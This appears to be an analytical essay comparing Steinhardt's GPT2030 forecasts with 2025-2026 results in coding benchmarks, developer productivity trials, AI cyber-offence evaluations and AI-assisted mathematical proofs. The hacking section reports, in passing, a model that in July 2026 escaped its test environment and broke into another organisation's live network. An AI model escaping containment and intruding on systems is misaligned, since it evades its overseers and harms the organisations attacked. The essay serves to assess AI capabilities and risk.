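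The models of 2026 would very probably score above 80% on APPS. On LiveCodeBench, a newer set of contest problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% in September 2026, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026). The next two models were within about a point, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark. A high score on APPS would now be fairly weak evidence of coding ability, because the published benchmark includes 232,421 human-written solutions, and a model trained on the web may have seen many of them.

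### Repairing real software

Epoch AI based its 2025 forecasts on two benchmarks that are closer to an engineer's job. One of them, SWE-bench, uses reports of real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Most people use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems, nearly all of which are small fixes to one or two files. The best score was around 70% when Epoch wrote, and the trend at the time pointed to models solving the benchmark in 2026.

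By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had created the Verified set in 2024 to weed out faulty problems, but its reviewers re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task.

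OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of the original repairs. Gemini could reproduce a repair, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID.

The audit found about 82 faulty problems. If these were out of reach, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best model's 80.9% would already have been 97% of the available marks. The limit isn't strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with some help from memory. Taken at face value, the scores suggested that progress was slowing. If the best score's log-odds had kept rising at the pace of those six months, it would not have reached 95% until the spring of 2028.

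Epoch's date was about right if "solved" means that models have reached the limit of what the benchmark can measure. Its forecast was less accurate about what a solved benchmark would look like, since its curve runs to 100%. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers.

RE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering with tasks that resemble take-home assignments for job candidates and take a person about eight hours. Epoch AI expected models to solve it in 2027, a forecast that is still unresolved. In 2025, AI agents could already beat people on these tasks when both had up to a couple of hours, at about a tenth of the human wage. Epoch's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for RE-Bench in 2025 was about right, so at least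 progress hadn't stalled by then.

### Programming contests

Unlike SWE-bench and RE-Bench, programming contests rank models against the best programmers in the world. Forecasters gave a 1% chance of "Yes" to RyanBeck's Metaculus question *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024* (2024), and it resolved "No".

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams. Google's Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five-hour limit for human teams. An OpenAI researcher told the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the company's model could compile and test its programs but had no internet access.

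The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo invite about a dozen of the strongest competitors and have two divisions. In the heuristic division, the task has no perfect answer and the highest score wins. In the algorithmic division, contestants need exact and efficient solutions to mathematically hard problems. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly won the ten-hour heuristic contest, and an OpenAI model came second after leading for most of it. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithmic division.

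A year later OpenAI won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, though he stressed how hard this was to estimate. In the algorithmic division the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve.

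Experts had not expected models to solve difficult contest problems so soon. *LiveCodeBench Pro* takes problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics, and keeps adding new ones so that models can't have seen the answers in training. Olympiad medallists label the problems and review the models' failed programs line by line. In mid-2025, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems on its first try and none of the hard ones.

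In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) to predict the best score on the hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the time the institute published these answers, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The panel disagreed a lot, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

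This result is less dramatic than it sounds, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved before. A model that solves 5 out of 15 could have a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. Even so, the result came within a few weeks, when the experts had allowed five years for it.

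Some contest problems are still hard for models. *InteractBench* (2026) collects those where the program isn't given all its input at the start and has to get the rest through a limited number of queries. The best model solved about 60% of the hard problems within five attempts. When the hidden information was a graph (a network of points and links), every model solved fewer than half the problems on its first try.

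### Developers at work

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large bodies of code that other people depend on, and the early evidence on this kind of work pointed the other way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code.

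Each developer listed real pieces of work, 246 in all and about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The computer equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

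so a negative number means that AI saved time. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results of both are below, next to what people had expected of the first.

| Estimate | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | |
| Developers' prediction beforehand | −24% | |
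| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The developers thought AI had shortened their working time by a fifth, when it had lengthened it by almost that much. This casts doubt on any estimate of AI's benefits based on users' own reports. The slowdown itself is harder to generalise. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five, many of them specific to experts working on mature projects. Fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before.

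Earlier studies had mostly found gains. In one, developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but the models' training data probably included many such servers. Field studies found 14 to 51% more output, measured in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. AI can raise all of these by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Epoch knew about the METR result and still forecast that assistants would raise the productivity of desk-based researchers by at least 10 to 20% by 2030. It used a trial of the coding assistant Copilot as the starting point for this forecast.

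METR's second trial covered more than 800 tasks, and developers now had agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. The original group's estimated 18% reduction in time per task would mean about 22% more tasks in an hour. But the confidence intervals for both groups include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

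The second trial missed the most enthusiastic users and the most suitable tasks, which made AI look less useful than it is, so the true time saving was probably larger, by an unknown amount. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration", a stronger claim than the measurements alone justify. METR also relied on conversations with the participants, although its first trial had shown that such impressions can be far off. The tools in the second trial are now about a year old.

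Both trials compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who are not, so they don't directly compare a model with a programmer. Still, if a model could do the whole job better than the developer, a two-hour task would take only as long as describing the work and checking the result. Savings of 4 or 18% are far smaller than that would produce. A task that drops from 20 hours to 2 comes fairly close, but developers kept such tasks out of the trial.

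Steinhardt defined a test for mathematics but not for coding. His closest equivalent was a remark that 80% on APPS would beat all but the very best people. By that standard, his forecast came true more than three years early, because OpenAI's system beat even the very best people in 2026, under contest rules and on problems with a clear measure of success.

The forecast hasn't come true for software engineering as a whole, where models would be compared with experienced engineers who also decide what to build and keep it running for years. Epoch doubted that any benchmark properly covers open-ended projects, such as developing a new database from a general description, so forecasters have no trend in scores to extrapolate. Several AI researchers had told Epoch to expect this order, with models taking over substantial programming tasks before they could compete at planning the work.

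## Forecasts and results in hacking

Steinhardt based his hacking forecast on his coding forecast, expecting that a model that got better at writing programs would also get better at breaking into them. He also thought a model could search large codebases for flaws more thoroughly than people can. His only real-world evidence was that people had already used ChatGPT to write malicious software, including a type that experts usually consider advanced.

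Steinhardt returned to hacking when he discussed misuse. A model can practise hacking easily because it can check whether each attack worked, and it can train on open-source software long before it touches anybody's network. GPT2030's owner could run a great many copies, or fewer copies at up to 125 times human speed. Steinhardt concluded that the system could quickly carry out sophisticated attacks on many targets in parallel.

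Steinhardt gave little evidence that GPT2030 would be superhuman at hacking. He had benchmark scores, a rate of improvement and a date from Metaculus for coding and mathematics, but none of these for hacking. By his own definition, then, the hacking forecast wasn't really a first-order forecast. He also never said which people GPT2030 would outperform at hacking.

### How researchers measure hacking

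In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a "flag" in a computer system, and contestants must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models such tasks at several levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. The same model scored close to the maximum on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level tasks. Forecasters had also mispredicted results on Cybench.

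These contests test one skill at a time, using planted weaknesses. Other tests use flaws from real software. For these, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between discovery (finding a flaw) and exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Attackers need both, while defenders can do a lot with discovery alone. Most benchmarks measure exploitation. ExploitGym, for instance, gives the model descriptions of 898 real flaws, so it doesn't have to find them.

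The security company Irregular groups challenges on real systems by how hard it expects them to be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34, or 15%.

Cyber ranges are the tests closest to a real attack. The model has to plan the whole operation against a simulated network, carry out dozens of steps and recover when something fails.

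### Comparing models with human experts

AISI also estimates how long each of its shorter tasks would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of them and asked experts to estimate the rest. From the models' results it calculates a time horizon, in this case the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, this was 16 minutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

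The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a similar study that the research firm Lyptus ran with ten security professionals. The best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about three hours. The table shows how fast these time horizons have grown. AISI calculated the last row from METR's data on software engineering.

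| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AI Security Institute, hacking, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AI Security Institute, hacking since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software engineering since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

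The recent rates of progress in hacking and software engineering are close, which supports the first step of Steinhardt's argument. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

Mythos Preview then went far above the trend. With a doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours only in August 2027. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't measure how far the model's ability extends beyond that. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate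 a horizon.

Results on cyber ranges improved just as quickly. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck, but the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

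AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

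Some reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Calling the model superhuman at this task would require knowing how long skilled people take to break into the same network. The conditions also favoured the model. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

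### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. Working on its own, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

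Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing members received a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy by then to tell good models apart.

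Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The jump in exploitation skill is fairly well established, because most of the benchmarks measure it.

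It is much harder to say how far discovery improved. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

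I find the curl result informative because it comes close to holding the target fixed, though one program that has already been searched thoroughly for flaws can't show how well the model does on neglected ones. Epoch thinks the practical gain in discovery came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter, which would save people a lot of checking.

A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards instead of withholding it. It limited a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users.

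### Cryptanalysis

AI has also produced results in breaking encryption, which Steinhardt's post didn't mention. The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number. The public record for factoring RSA's challenge numbers had been 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing software to run on faster chips, so the advance was more in engineering than in mathematics. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

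Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November involved new mathematics. Lattice problems underlie the encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a much faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, along with proofs supporting the security of some other lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the current US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

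### Attacks on many targets at once

For most of 2026 there was little sign of the mass attacks Steinhardt had predicted. At the start of November, experts still had not seen attackers exploit flaws more often, although software makers were finding far more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two reports may differ because attackers were switching to AI without attacking more often overall, or because the evidence took a while to arrive.

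Many of the recorded cases involve Artex, an open-source tool that appeared in the summer of 2026 and can turn any language model into a hacking agent. The FBI warned in November that people with little expertise could use it against several targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The alert, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, describes the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but the alert doesn't give the number of successful attempts.

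On 22 October the European Commission detected a cyberattack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave and other staff systems for more than ten days. It confirmed that the attackers had used AI but found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, as Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. By 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) was describing largely automated campaigns worldwide, with targets including government and law enforcement.

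So fast attacks on many targets arrived more than three years before 2030. Most of the recorded attacks weren't sophisticated. The NCSC said that attackers were using no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, despite the title of the FBI's notice. The notice gives no number of incidents, so outsiders can't measure the increase. The current tools are easy to detect, and investigators may be missing quieter attacks.

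A few more advanced autonomous attacks have occurred, but they began as tests. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment, found new flaws and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber-security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

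Criminals have been using cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to other models. The AI Security Institute found that one open model trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about the middle of 2027, and its developer will not be able to enforce safeguards on it. That would test the part of Steinhardt's forecast about sophisticated hacking well before 2030.

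### What defenders gained

Steinhardt discussed hacking as a form of misuse, but defenders were the first to benefit on a large scale. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that models such as Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The UK government used frontier models to find a flaw that could have exposed credentials to outsiders, and the AI Security Institute found set-up mistakes in its own cloud systems. The institute got its clearest results from the methods that took the most human effort.

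Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organisations can't yet rely on autonomous systems to defend them. But the NCSC said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

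## Forecasts and results in mathematics

Steinhardt had more evidence for his forecast in mathematics than in hacking. The best score on MATH had risen by more than 30 points in a year, and he saw several easy ways to raise it further, such as reducing arithmetic errors and finding better training data. He also drew on Metaculus, whose forecasters expected a score of 92% by 2025 and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. He went further than the forecasters and thought that by 2030 the model would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems that someone else had stated clearly.

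### Why mathematics looked like the easiest target

Steinhardt thought GPT2030 would have the most effect on work that suits a model's skills, needs little new data from the outside world, and either splits into small, reliable steps or gives clear feedback. Mathematics meets all three conditions. It needs no laboratory, and a proof is either right or wrong. Evolution didn't adapt people for mathematics as it did for seeing or walking, so they have less of an advantage over a model. Steinhardt also put the number of mathematicians in the United States at only about 3,000, and estimated that GPT2030's copies could produce at least ten times the profession's annual output every few days.

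Checking a proof by hand can take experts months, which is too slow for training a model. Proof assistants such as Lean automate the checking. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. A model can attempt thousands of proofs this way and learn from those that pass. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to compare the two.

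Epoch AI saw a possible obstacle in the training data. It noted that many research areas rest on a handful of papers, and that mathematicians publish finished proofs without the failed attempts that led to them. A model trained on such papers therefore gets little information about how people find proofs.

### From the Olympiad to FrontierMath

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. AI models reached gold-medal level in July 2025, about three years before the Metaculus date, although none of them solved problem 6, usually the hardest. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that a model would solve the hardest problem that year, and she reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that several systems scored a perfect 42 that July. MATH, the subject of the 92% forecast, was easier. By 2025 Epoch considered models to have largely solved the AIME, an American school contest harder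 than MATH.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was meant to challenge AI for longer than it did. Its questions go up to expert level, and the answers are numbers or simple expressions that a computer can check. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, in the near term, the hardest ones could be solved only by an expert in the area or by someone like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software. The best score on the original problems rose from about 2% to about 24% in December 2024. When Epoch introduced the harder tier 4 in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised tier 4 and solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

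Epoch's 2025 report said that models could solve benchmarks like FrontierMath "as early as 2027", so even its early date was a few months too late. It also warned that models might solve questions with numerical answers by brute force, in which case a high score would overstate their mathematical reasoning.

The mathematicians whom Epoch quoted expected a model that could solve FrontierMath to check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people set the direction of research. One of them, Richard Borcherds, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. But by mid-August 2026, before anyone had finished tier 4 of FrontierMath, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples. In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance that an AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal that year. In August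 she decided that this had happened in spirit, though several people told her that the models still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper.

### Open problems in the autumn of 2026

On 10 August Anthropic described what happened when an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

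The sum converges when the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of $s$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, $\zeta(s)=0$ only when the real part of $s$ is ½. If he was right, the usual formula for the number of primes below $x$ is off by little more than $\sqrt{x}$, so roughly the first half of its digits are correct.

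Claude failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. This was reasonable as a statement about the mathematics. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and any exceptions could be too rare to affect the percentage.

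On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a different Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. People had solved only one of the seven before. The model proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down.

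OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model, mostly with a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the figures within days. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find by searching, and the rest were general proofs. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

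About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It comes down to two formulas for an $n\times n$ table of numbers $a_{ij}$:

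$$\det A=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm} A=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i\sigma(i)}$$

The determinant and the permanent both add up one product for each way $\sigma$ of picking one entry from every row and column. The determinant also gives half of the products a minus sign. These signs make many terms cancel, so a computer can find the determinant in about $n^3$ steps. The new result is that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so there is no comparable shortcut. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean. The better-known question of whether P equals NP is still open.

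### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, along with a generalisation to a larger family of functions. He had worked on it with Claude, starting with an easier version of the problem and steering the search towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers essential, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

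The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to get through it. The Lean community had certified it a day later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
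2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the result. Two of these come with a proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

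### What the trends missed

Epoch said in 2025 that AI might plausibly prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030, but its method gave no date because there was no rising score to extrapolate. AI proved such theorems about a year later. The October release is the clearest example, since most of its results needed only one prompt. The Riemann proof is a weaker example because an expert guided Claude for months.

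Even without a trend line, Epoch could have estimated the probability that AI would prove such theorems, as Steinhardt did in 2023. He had no benchmark for research proofs either, and used his judgement to extrapolate from contest problems to professional mathematics. This brought his forecast closer to what happened than a forecast limited to measurable trends could have been.

The August episode points to another difficulty. News about an open problem usually covers mathematicians' progress on it, and they had made no new progress on the Riemann hypothesis. But the model working on it had become more capable. Three months before the proof, a forecaster who watched only the problem would have had no sign that a proof was coming.

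Even careful tests went out of date within months. In February 2026, *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark built from mathematicians' recent work, found a substantial gap between widely available models and research-level proficiency. In June, Nature reported that the best system had solved 6 of 10 research problems, under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). By October, the best score on a new set of 10 problems was 9.

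OpenAI's 4,000 problems could in principle provide the missing trend once there is a second result, because the 6% success rate is far enough above zero to fit a curve. But such rates depend heavily on who picks the problems, and Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

### Has anyone run Steinhardt's test?

Steinhardt gave even odds that, on five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, GPT2030 would "solve a larger fraction of problems than the median faculty" at the University of California, San Diego, and work faster. Apparently nobody has run this test, which would require the university's mathematicians to agree to compete. The journal is free to read online, so a fair test would need theorems too recent for the model to have seen their proofs.

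The nearest substitute is First Proof, the project behind the two scores of 6 and 9. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, so no model can have read the answers. In the June round, the systems had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists then graded each solution without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

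Five systems took part in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems by itself for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that coordinates several models, solved 9 for $1,888. First Proof says that both solved two more than in June. That would make ProofCouncil's June score 7, but Nature reported 6. The difference may be because the October figures don't count flaws in citation and exposition. The one system built on an open model, Kimi K3, solved none.

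These results give a rough idea of how Steinhardt's test would go. Suppose theorems from the journal are about as hard as First Proof's problems, and the median professor in San Diego, who probably works in another field, proves two of the five. A model that proves 70% of such theorems would then prove more than the professor about 84% of the time, or 53% if the professor proves three. A model that proves 90% would do so 99% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a system that gets through ten problems in a day.

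Solving 7 out of 10 problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The problems' difficulty is also hard to compare with that of published theorems. First Proof's human proofs ran to at most 12 pages in October, and published theorems often need more. But Abouzaid and colleagues first tried the June problems on several leading models, and none solved any of the ten they kept. A random sample from a journal would include easier problems. On balance, the best systems of late 2026 would probably pass, more than three years before Steinhardt's date.

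### Questions, explanations and credit

Steinhardt also wrote that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research, a much larger claim than that it could win a contest at proving theorems. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, divides research into three parts: coming up with a big question, breaking it into smaller ones, and proving the answers to those. First Proof tests only the last part because it is the easiest to measure. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

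Models are still poor at explaining their proofs. In the June round, the specialists often found that proofs gave routine steps in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step with only a phrase like "standard arguments". In October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Alpöge tried to produce a written version of the Riemann proof, got more than 250,000 pages, and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). OpenAI published a written proof with its Navier–Stokes result, but Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that it does not correspond to the Lean proof. A correct Lean proof therefore would not establish that the written argument is correct.

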